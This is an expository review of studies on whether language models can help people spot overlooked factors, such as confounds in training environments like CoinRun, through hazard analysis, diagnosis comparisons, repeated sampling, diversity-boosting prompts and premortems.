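In *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables*, Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2025) removed one variable at a time from published causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. They gave a model the rest of the graph and had it suggest five variables for the gap. When bronchitis was missing from a graph about breathlessness in smokers, the suggestions were chronic bronchitis, emphysema, asthma, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

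They ran a separate test on confounders from three graphs, and the results varied widely between models:

| Model | Car insurance | Patient monitoring | Protein signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Mixtral | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Mistral | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Neural | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Llama | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Zephyr | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

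Some of these graphs are decades old, so the models could have been reproducing them from memory. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could list every variable in six of the eight graphs in the main benchmark, including the ones on patient monitoring and car insurance. But memorization doesn't seem to explain the successes. In the main test, another model gave GPT-4's suggestions scores of only 0.53 and 0.56 on two graphs whose variables GPT-4 could list in full. The suggestions scored 0.98 on an Alzheimer's graph for which it could list about half the variables, and 0.78 on a legal graph for which it could list none.

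A harder problem for our question is that the graph showed the models that a variable was missing and which other variables it was connected to. The models did better when the missing variable had more connections. Nobody designing CoinRun had a similar cue pointing to the coin's position. The results show that models can retrieve many confounders when the context narrows the search, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would notice a missing variable without such a cue.

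The scoring also compares every suggestion with a single removed variable. Emphysema is a good suggestion for a cause of breathlessness in smokers, but it earns credit only for its similarity to bronchitis, the variable that was removed. The five suggestions are also all lung diseases, even though the list looks varied. Similarly, a list of five lighting changes to a training environment would look varied, but none of them would move the coin.

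### Looking for weaknesses in published papers

Reviewing a study is closer to looking for confounds, because the reader has to work out from a description of the set-up what could mislead. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares four models with seven experts on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling one that causes breast tumours in mice contributes to breast cancer in people. Three experts assessed each paper. For the 75 written answers with responses from all three experts, the researchers used GPT-5 to score how much any two answers overlapped.

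A model's answer overlapped with an expert's about as much as two experts' answers did, but two models' answers overlapped considerably more. When asked about a paper's limitations, experts tended to raise different but compatible points, while the models raised similar ones. Each model's answer also covered points from several experts instead of matching just one.

The researchers then combined the three experts' answers and checked by hand what each model had left out or added:

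| Model | Omissions | Additions that the paper supports | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 51 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 62 | 7 |

A study that treated the experts' answers as complete would have counted all the additions as errors. Many were extra detail about methods, but some were limitations the experts had missed. For example, preserved tissue samples can lose genetic material, which makes a virus harder to detect. The comparison is also between one model and three people, so nearly equal numbers of omissions and additions are a good result for the models.

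The models tended to omit the same things. They often failed to comment on sample size or say which country a study came from, and they were less likely than experts to point out possible errors or missing information. These points belong to the group that only people named. The panel did not share this blind spot, so a designer working with a model could still fill the gap. Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues compared reporting checklists for rheumatology studies in *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* and likewise found that models agreed less with senior experts on complex questions of method.

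However, the questionnaire may have caused some of these omissions. It had separate questions about sample size, country and errors, and each model received the whole questionnaire at once. A model might have left these points out of its general answers because it covered them under the separate questions. The models also wrote longer answers than the experts, which gave them more chances to mention the same thing and could explain some of the overlap between them.

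A test with contradictions gives a better idea of why models miss things. A human reader had found 13 places where a paper contradicted itself. Given the full papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found only one of them, and the other two models found none. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. Together, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also found six contradictions that the human reader had missed. So the models could recognise most of the contradictions but missed them in full papers. Going through an environment piece by piece might help in the same way, although in this test the researchers chose passages they knew contained contradictions.

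### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have to list ways a system could cause harm before it does, and they can't know whether the list is complete. Qi and colleagues tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT on a method in which an analyst examines each command in a system for ways it could be unsafe, such as coming too late or lasting too long. They compared its output with published expert analyses of an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand.

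When the researchers asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found new unsafe actions but missed some on the experts' lists. When they guided ChatGPT through the method step by step, it covered everything on those lists and added more. But the expert lists were short, with only four entries for the braking command.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. A template built around the method increased the share of ChatGPT's answers that were correct, but it yielded 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general prompt. Qi and colleagues suspect that the template made ChatGPT more conservative. That could be a disadvantage for a designer looking for confounds, because irrelevant suggestions are easier to discard than missing ones are to notice.

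Judging a model's additions on their merits avoids counting good ones as errors. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people reviewed 50 unsafe actions written by a model and rated 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. These ratings don't measure what the model left out. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, compared completeness in a small manufacturing case. Its structured workflow, which lets a model look up documents, improved on an ordinary chatbot but produced a less complete analysis than experts working alone.

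Similarity to an expert's document can be a poor measure of overlap. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models fill in hazard worksheets for a chemical plant diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19–37% of the scenarios they wrote were valid. Hazard worksheets share a layout and vocabulary, so two can look similar while describing different hazards.

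*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on car safety, using cases of unintended acceleration from industrial projects. Each of the nine models described what could go wrong in a given driving scenario. With worked examples in the prompt, all of them scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.20 for matching the experts' account of how the danger arises in that scenario. The models often left out road curvature, slippery surfaces, visibility and the layout of traffic, even though the prompt had described the road, the weather and the visibility. A model that reads an environment's settings file could omit a factor in the same way, even though the file gives the factor's name and value.

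Models may also have trouble with combinations of factors. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models readings from several sensors. The models almost always noticed when one reading passed its limit. When several readings were high but each stayed below its own limit, all five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning. Iqbal didn't test people on the same scenarios, so people may or may not share this omission. Some confounds also depend on a combination of factors, such as the ratio of chests to keys that misled the game-playing agents.

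All these comparisons use lists that experts wrote without seeing the model's. In ordinary work an engineer may read the model's list first, and the two lists will then overlap partly because of that. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that the model's categories shape what the engineer looks for, and that checking its entries leaves less time to search for new ones. Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that checking takes 60–70% of the effort. The remedy is for people and the model to write their lists separately and merge them afterwards, which takes little extra effort.

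### Medical diagnosis, where joint misses can be counted

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. An editorial board had approved the correct diagnosis for each case before anyone tried to solve it, so the answer key didn't depend on the lists being compared. The researchers could therefore count the cases where both a physician and a model failed.

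The physicians had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked each of five models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2) for its five most likely diagnoses. Software then translated every answer into standard medical terms, so different names for one disease counted as a match.

Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31–51% of those, depending on the model. The models failed in 34–54% of cases, and individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30–38% of those. Zöller and colleagues describe humans and models as complementary, and combining human and model answers improved accuracy. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

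But complementary doesn't mean independent. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, and in no more than 38% of the cases a model missed. The reported ranges are narrow enough to work out how often both failed with the most and least accurate models:

| Who worked on the case | Both fail, if misses were independent | Both fail, actual | Both fail, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician and the best model | 17% | 24% | 34% |
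| One physician and the worst model | 26% | 34% | 49% |
| Five physicians and the best model | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Five physicians and the worst model | 12% | 19% | 22% |

The last column shows the result if every case missed by one side were also missed by the other. The actual figures fall between the two extremes. The correlation between one physician's misses and the best model's is about 0.3, which is a moderate shared blind spot in the sense used here. The best model still halves the share of cases that a lone physician gets wrong.

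The same model helps a group of physicians less than it helps one. Five physicians together missed 22% of cases, and adding the best model's list would lower that to 15%, about twice the rate expected if the model's misses were independent of the physicians'. This is consistent with the idea that models pool knowledge from many specialists, and so should add less to a panel than to one person. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the cases all five physicians miss are hard for everyone.

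Some features of the data affect these numbers. Physicians could stop after one diagnosis, while the models had to give five, so some of the physicians' misses may reflect short lists. Any correct answer the software failed to recognise would have counted as a miss, and an unusual term in the answer key could have created misses for both physicians and models. The board chose cases partly for their teaching value and may have left out very rare or difficult ones.

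Zöller and colleagues also found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than a physician and a model who were both wrong. This matters when a group votes, because scattered wrong answers rarely outvote a correct one. A list of confounds, however, includes a factor if even one proposer names it, whatever the others suggest. For such a list, how often all the proposers miss a factor is more informative than how often they agree on a wrong answer.

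### Do models only repeat designers?

Models found limitations that three cancer experts had missed and correct diagnoses that physicians had missed, so it is not literally true that models only repeat what designers already know. But the evidence suggests that people and models miss the same things more often than they would by chance. The diagnosis data support this directly. The heart trial points the same way, since models were better at recognising the familiar variables than those that experts added after thinking about the trial more carefully.

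Low recall is a different problem from a shared blind spot. The worst model in the diagnosis study missed 54% of cases, more than the average physician, but still solved 31% of the cases that a physician had failed. Similarly, a model that would be a poor replacement for a designer could still help one. A model that reproduced the designer's list exactly would have 100% recall but add nothing. When a designer already has a list, the model's value depends on how many useful factors it adds, which recall against that list doesn't measure.

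Diagnosis is an imperfect guide to training environments. A case describes someone who is ill, so the physician knows there is something to find, as when auditing an agent that has already misbehaved. Someone listing confounds before training starts doesn't know that. Every correct answer was also a recognised disease that at least one physician, the one who wrote up the case, had already identified, whereas the factor that matters in a new environment may be one nobody has written about. If designers and models both miss factors because nobody has written about them, joint misses should be more common in training environments than in medicine, and the correlation of about 0.3 could be an underestimate. It could also be out of date, because the five models are several generations old and no one has repeated the calculation with current ones.

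Reviewing papers is more like the designer's task, because nothing has visibly gone wrong and the reader has to imagine what might have. But a paper's writers have already picked out the details worth reporting, many of which journals require. An environment's code has no methods section that picks out the designer's choices. In CoinRun, a level-generation rule sets the coin's position, and a reader would have to see that rule as a choice before thinking to question it.

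## Does sampling one model many times reach less obvious factors?

The coin's position might be missing from one of a model's answers and appear in the next, because language models generate text partly at random. Asking again costs almost nothing, so a designer could ask the same question a thousand times and pool the answers. Whether that helps depends mainly on how rarely the model's answers include the factor.

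### How many answers a rare factor takes

Suppose each answer names a certain factor with probability p, and each comes from a fresh conversation, so that the answers are independent. The probability that all n answers leave the factor out is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Probability of naming the factor in one answer | Still missing after 10 answers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
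| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Ten answers are usually enough to include a factor as common as lighting. A factor with a probability of p = 0.001 of appearing in any one answer will probably be absent from 100 answers, and will be absent from 1,000 more than a third of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing a rare factor at least once, a designer needs roughly 3/p answers, which is 3,000 in this case.

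Preference training makes common answers more common, so reaching a rare one takes more samples. In the earlier example with four factors, sharpening cut the probability of naming the helper bot's competence from 1 in 20 to 1 in 146. The number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing that factor at least once rises from 59 to 436, which is tedious but feasible.

Sampling a model repeatedly with the same prompt cannot produce a factor that has zero probability under that prompt, but a different prompt might. Suppose a model names a factor in 1% of its answers to one of ten possible prompts, and never in answers to the other nine. A designer who picks one prompt at random and uses it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing the factor. Using each prompt 100 times takes the same number of answers and raises the chance to 63%.

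### Temperature

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, and the probability of choosing that token is proportional to

$$e^{z_i/T}$$

where T is the temperature. Raising T from 1 to 2 therefore replaces the ratio between any two probabilities with its square root. If the model prefers one token to another by 300 to 1, a temperature of 2 shrinks the preference to about 17 to 1.

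Zhang and colleagues compare the effect of preference training to a change of temperature, so raising the temperature could cancel that effect in a single choice between sensible options. But a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and at most points in a sentence nearly all of them make no sense. For example, the most likely token might have probability 0.9, while 33 sensible alternatives have 0.003 each and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.001. A temperature of 2 raises the combined probability of the sensible alternatives from 10% to 18%, but it raises that of the nonsensical tokens from 0.1% to 72%. After three such choices in a row, only about 2% of the answers still make sense.

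Real models have a similar problem. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that they gave high probability to a few favourite tokens, followed by a long tail that mixed sensible and senseless ones. To test a token, they had the model continue from it to the end of the answer, and a second model judged whether the result was acceptable.

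The usual remedy is to sample only from the highest-ranked tokens. Since good tokens also occur far down the ranking, any cutoff either discards some of them or lets in bad ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that these losses multiply over the length of an answer. For example, if a strict cutoff drops a fifth of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 11% of the valid answers can still appear, however often the designer asks. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. Even a recent model, GPT-5.5, kept replying "Valparaíso, Chile" when the researchers asked it to name a random city.

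### Different words for the same idea

A higher temperature may also change only the phrasing. "Vary the lighting", "randomise the brightness" and "train under different lamps" all name one factor. Because the model chooses one token at a time, it can take a different route through the sentence on every attempt and still arrive at the same idea. If each answer names exactly one factor, its entropy (a measure of how unpredictable it is) splits into two parts:

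$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{factor}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{factor})$$

If a model always names lighting but phrases it in a thousand equally likely ways, its text has high entropy even though its choice of factor has zero entropy.

Common measures of variety don't separate differences in wording from differences in ideas well. Most researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and calculate how closely the embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. In an example from *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they used different words, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. People phrase things in more varied ways than models do, so embeddings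 can exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are.

### Counting distinct ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, generate 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. They discarded any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 ideas per topic remained, and the number of distinct ideas eventually stopped growing, even though each prompt listed the earlier titles and asked the model not to repeat them.

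Some of that plateau may come from the filter, because a new idea has to differ from every earlier one. If 1% of pairs of truly different ideas scored above 0.8, a new idea would have a 13% chance of passing the filter against 200 earlier ones. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs by hand, which should limit such errors but can't rule them out.

Expert reviewers also rated the agent's top ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. A model can evidently produce a novel idea and still repeat itself over thousands of attempts.

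### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported repetition on a larger scale. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When they sampled at a temperature of 2, with a cutoff that adapts to the model's confidence, 81% of answer pairs from the same model still scored above 0.7.

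In their best-known example, they asked for a metaphor about time. They described the answers as forming two clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer models much the same request 50 times each and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other images were rarer still. They conclude that there is one dominant metaphor with many less common alternatives, and they found the same pattern in the original researchers' data.

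This tail helps a designer only if repeated sampling reaches it, and much of it came from answers that listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Of the 750 answers, 132 were lists of this kind, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared in an answer with a single metaphor. The river accounted for 85.1% of the 617 single-metaphor answers, and an image absent from all 617 probably has a p below about 0.005.

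Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, close to 0.1. Answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. In another version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

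As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues emphasised changes to training, while Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording the prompt would be enough. They tried five alternative prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five generally raised embedding-based measures of diversity, and the poet prompt more than tripled one of them.

The effect on ideas was much smaller. Among answers that a model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest prompts. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy) rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be chance. Rewording the prompt seems to have made the most common idea less likely without clearly adding new ones. That could still help a designer, because a factor that rises from 1% to 2% of answers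 takes half as many attempts to find.

Neither group had a usable sample of human answers. In the time example, people might give the river answer nearly as often as models do, because they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared model answers with human ones on a different set of questions. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a dataset in which volunteers had also written answers, usually about three per prompt. They then collected 50 answers to each prompt from 23 models with downloadable weights.

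Answers from one model had an average embedding similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. A shared topic can't explain the difference, because the people answered the same prompts. Length doesn't explain it either, although the models wrote about four times as much. The models were still more repetitive than people when the researchers compared short strings of letters instead of embeddings, and keeping only the first 500 characters of each answer barely changed that result. Answers from one model were more repetitive than answers from a group of people in all 13 languages. Answers from different models were also more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

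Davey and colleagues acknowledge that comparing one model with several people isn't a like-for-like test of creativity. But the comparison is close to the choice a designer faces between asking one model again and asking more colleagues. The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sampling one model while it thinks in different languages produces more varied answers and covers more cultural knowledge.

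### Verbalized sampling

The metaphor lists are a reason to ask for several answers at once. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the designer also asks the model to state the probability of each answer. For example, the designer might ask for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The designer can repeat the request and pool the lists, or ask only for answers with a stated probability below some threshold.

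The reasoning is that a preference for typical answers affects different requests differently. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical response to a request for five jokes and their probabilities is a spread of jokes, which may resemble the spread the model learned before preference training. The model writes the stated probabilities as text, so they need not match how often it would give each answer.

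Zhang and colleagues compared the method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for an ordinary list. Each method produced 30 answers per topic, and the list methods produced them five at a time. The diversity score is 100 times one minus the average similarity:

| Task | One answer at a time | Ordinary list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
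| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. Most of that gain came from asking for a list, and adding stated probabilities raised the list's score by 6% to 20%. When people rated how different pairs of answers were, verbalized sampling also scored highest on all three tasks, though for jokes it barely beat the ordinary list, at 3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale. Lower probability thresholds increased diversity further in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and larger models generally gained more than smaller ones.

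In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking a model for all possible answers produced more distinct answers than repeatedly asking it for one. They tested 18 open models on questions from real conversations and collected 50 answers per question. With a randomly chosen model, the 50 answers included about 14 distinct ones when each prompt asked for one answer, and about 28 when it asked for all possible answers. Average quality, as rated by another model on a ten-point scale, was 4.9 with the first prompt and 3.7 with the second, where answers tended to get worse further down the list.

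The plain list is therefore the obvious place for a designer to start. Its later entries are more likely to be poor, but a designer looking for an overlooked factor has more reason to read them than someone choosing a joke does.

### Product ideas

Two studies from 2026 tested a wider range of prompting strategies on product ideas, where people also had to search a large space without knowing the right answer. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked for products that college students could buy for less than $50. They compared students' ideas with ideas from GPT-4o, an older model, and scored diversity as one minus average similarity:

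| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, with a random persona for each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, drafting ideas and then making them more varied | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary lists of 100 | 0.679 |
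| GPT-4o, making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh conversation | 0.452 |

The last row shows the method that the simple formula describes, and it gave the least variety. Independent conversations make the probabilities easy to calculate, but each one starts again from the same most likely answers. When the model writes a list, the earlier items are part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased diversity modestly, from 0.618 to 0.679, and above 1 the output often stopped making sense.

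A random persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, helped far more than a random sonnet because a persona has its own needs to design for, while a sonnet has little to do with inventing products. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept adding similar features, especially scents.

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether generating more ideas helps. For each of 200 student ideas, they measured the distance (one minus similarity) to the nearest idea from GPT-4o. Increasing the number of model ideas from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average distance by only about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478. The student idea that was hardest to match remained far from every model idea, with its distance falling only from 0.762 to 0.711. The researchers stress that coverage was still improving at 1,000 ideas.

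*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* uses categories rather than embeddings for its main comparison. The researchers collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions. A model then sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89.

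Giving the model ordinary personas let it cover as many combinations as the people did. Sessions with randomly chosen personas, including a retired politician and an ink chemist, covered 208, while sessions with the personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs covered 164. Different personas give the model different starting points, much like the ten prompts in the earlier calculation. They also made each session more repetitive, because the model stayed close to its character's interests.

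To counter this, the researchers had the model write short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from each other, and only then develop the ideas. In a comparison with 83 participants or sessions per group, this raised the ordinary model's coverage from 85 combinations to 152. Adding personas raised it to 240, compared with 196 for people. Asking people to draft and revise in a similar way didn't help; they covered 184.

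The same strategies also helped newer models, but using a newer model did not by itself remove the problem. In groups of ten sessions, the first ideas covered an average of 8.7 of the 28 basic categories with GPT-4o and 4.2 with the more recent GPT-5.6, while people's first ideas covered 14.3. Terwiesch and colleagues had found that most later models produced more diverse ideas than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini, which kept suggesting desk organisers, produced less diverse ones. A designer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will start from less obvious factors.

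### Does more variety mean better coverage?

None of these researchers asked for confounds, and variety isn't coverage. The expected number of distinct factors in n independent answers is

$$D = \sum_{f}\left[1-(1-p_f)^n\right]$$

where the sum runs over every factor the model might name. To get coverage, the sum should include only the confounds that matter, and the result should be divided by their number. A prompt can raise D simply by making irrelevant factors more likely. Forty suggestions about colours, textures and background music would count as more varied than a list of ten that included the coin's position, but they would be much less useful in CoinRun.

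Scoring quality as well as variety doesn't necessarily solve this. Liu and colleagues add up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divide by the highest possible total. On everyday questions, the best single model by this measure was OLMo-2 1B, one of the smallest they tested. It gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of around 3 out of 10. Many mediocre answers can therefore outscore a few good ones. But a single confound may decide which goal the agent learns, and listing many harmless ones doesn't make up for missing it.

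The distance from each student idea to the nearest model idea comes closer to measuring coverage because its targets are fixed. But people supplied those targets, so this measure, like recall against an expert's list, can't detect ideas that both the students and the model missed. Comparing a model's variety with a human group's has the same limitation, because the model could cover as many combinations as people do and still miss the ones they overlook.

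Ideas that a model misses may also matter more in training than in product design. Terwiesch and colleagues found that student ideas very different from anything the original GPT-4 had suggested tended to appeal less to potential buyers, so a company might lose little by missing them. But overlooked confounds are not necessarily less important, as the coin in CoinRun showed.

If 1,000 answers include only 12 distinct factors, they cover at most 12 confounds, and a designer should change the prompt before asking again. A high count means only that there are more factors to check. A better test of a prompt would use environments with known confounds and record how often the model's answers include them, which estimates p directly. If a new prompt raised p from 0.001 to 0.01, the designer would need about 300 answers instead of 3,000 for the same chance of finding the confound, even if the diversity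 score stayed the same.

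## Does asking the model what others missed help?

A designer who wants a model to propose rare factors more often could ask for them directly. Adversarial prompting here means asking a model what a competent designer would overlook, giving it the role of a critic, or forbidding it to repeat factors already on a list.

For CoinRun, a designer could ask the model which features of the levels an experienced game developer would forget to vary. In a critic's prompt, the designer might tell the model that the agent has not really learned to collect coins and ask it to explain what the agent learned instead. In an exclusion prompt, the designer would list layout, enemies, backgrounds and level length, and ask what other features could be varied.

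Asking a model what people overlook has a weakness, because the most likely answer is an oversight people often write about. The coin's position has been one of these since Langosco and colleagues moved it, so a model might well name it. In a new environment, the same question tends to produce oversights that are already well known. Asking the model to act as a critic helps only if it criticizes the right thing. It could raise many objections to the reward, the amount of training and the physics without mentioning the coin.

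### The arithmetic of a ban

Exclusion is the easiest of these prompts to analyse. Suppose a model that has to name one factor to vary in CoinRun picks layout with probability 0.40, enemies with 0.25, backgrounds with 0.15 and level length with 0.10. These four hold 90% of the probability, and the coin's position has only 0.002. If a ban removes the four and changes nothing else, the probability of any other factor f becomes

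$$q(f)=\frac{p(f)}{1-P(L)}$$

where p(f) is its probability before the ban and P(L) is the total probability of the banned list L. Here the denominator is 0.1, so every remaining factor becomes ten times as likely. The coin's position rises to 0.02, and the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it falls from about 1,500 to about 150.

The ban leaves the remaining factors in the same order, and a factor with zero probability stays at zero. A designer could get the same list without a ban by sampling more answers and discarding repeats, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas. In this simple picture, the ban saves the designer work but doesn't add any factors the model couldn't already propose.

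Asking the model what others missed can save a lot of work if the designer adds each new answer to the ban. Suppose every factor is half as likely as the one before it, so that the tenth has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Reaching the tenth factor then takes 1,024 answers on average without a ban, but about ten with a growing ban.

That calculation assumes that the model treats a ban on lighting as a ban on brightness, shadows and lamps too. If it doesn't, each variant can take the place of a different suggestion. The calculation also assumes that the ban only filters answers the model would have given anyway, but a ban adds text to the prompt, which can change how the model ranks answers. A list that mentions enemies and level length might lead the model to suggest other things the level generator controls, including the coin's position, even if the original prompt would never have produced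 it. A list full of backgrounds and textures might lead to more suggestions about appearance. A designer can check whether the ranking has changed by counting how often two unlisted factors appear with and without the ban. If the ban only filters, the ratio between them should stay the same.

Banning a growing list of earlier ideas can also stop working. Si and colleagues prompted the model not to repeat earlier titles, but it still ran out of distinct research ideas.

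### Critics and second drafts

It is hard to find studies that test whether asking a model to act as a critic helps it list confounds. The hazard-analysis studies that Siddique reviews mostly measure whether a model's output is useful or correct. In one, 64% of responses contained something useful, and in another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT wrote. Neither figure shows whether a model prompted as a critic would find hazards that it misses with a plain prompt.

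Results from other tasks suggest that giving a model a role mostly changes how often familiar ideas appear. Schaeffer and colleagues' poet prompt, for example, made the most common idea rarer without clearly adding new ones.

The effect of repeated self-critique depends on the instructions. In the studies of product ideas, asking only for bolder ideas made them more alike, while asking for ideas that were also different from each other added variety. For CoinRun, asking the model to be more critical could turn "vary the enemies" into separate suggestions about their speed, size and colour. Asking for a factor unlike anything on the list is more likely to produce one unrelated to enemies.

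A general instruction to think again doesn't necessarily help people either. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which teaching medical students cognitive forcing, a set of habits for stopping to question a first diagnosis, didn't reduce their diagnostic errors. One possible reason is that reminding people to consider alternatives doesn't tell them what the alternatives are.

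### Premortems

A premortem gives the critic something more definite to explain. The project leader tells the team that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each member writes down every reason they can think of. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the leader uses the combined list to strengthen the plan.

Klein, who popularised the premortem in 2007, wrote that imagining an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". In *The premortem*, Collins checked this claim against the only study Klein cited. In that study, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they treated it as uncertain. They didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the study can't show that people identified reasons more correctly.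 A designer who lists thirteen factors instead of ten improves coverage only if at least one of the extra three matters.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues is more relevant because it checked participants' lists of risks against a real historical case. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes and used either brainstorming or a premortem. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and were better at identifying the serious problems that the real planners had missed.

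That is encouraging, since those problems resemble confounds that a designer has overlooked. But 101 people make at most 25 teams, and all worked on the same scenario. Premortems also usually begin with people writing alone. Some of their advantage over brainstorming could come from that step, which a team could adopt without imagining a failure.

Other experiments measured confidence. In a study by Veinott and colleagues that Collins also describes, 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found a drop in confidence among students judging a plan for dealing with a security breach. Lower confidence might persuade a designer to keep looking, but it doesn't show where to look.

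In experiments on sports predictions and personal goals with 2,345 participants in total, Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but also made people more inclined to blame causes outside their control. Premortems did not lead people to do more to improve their results. If designers react the same way, they might blame the simulator or the learning algorithm rather than their own choice of where to put the coin.

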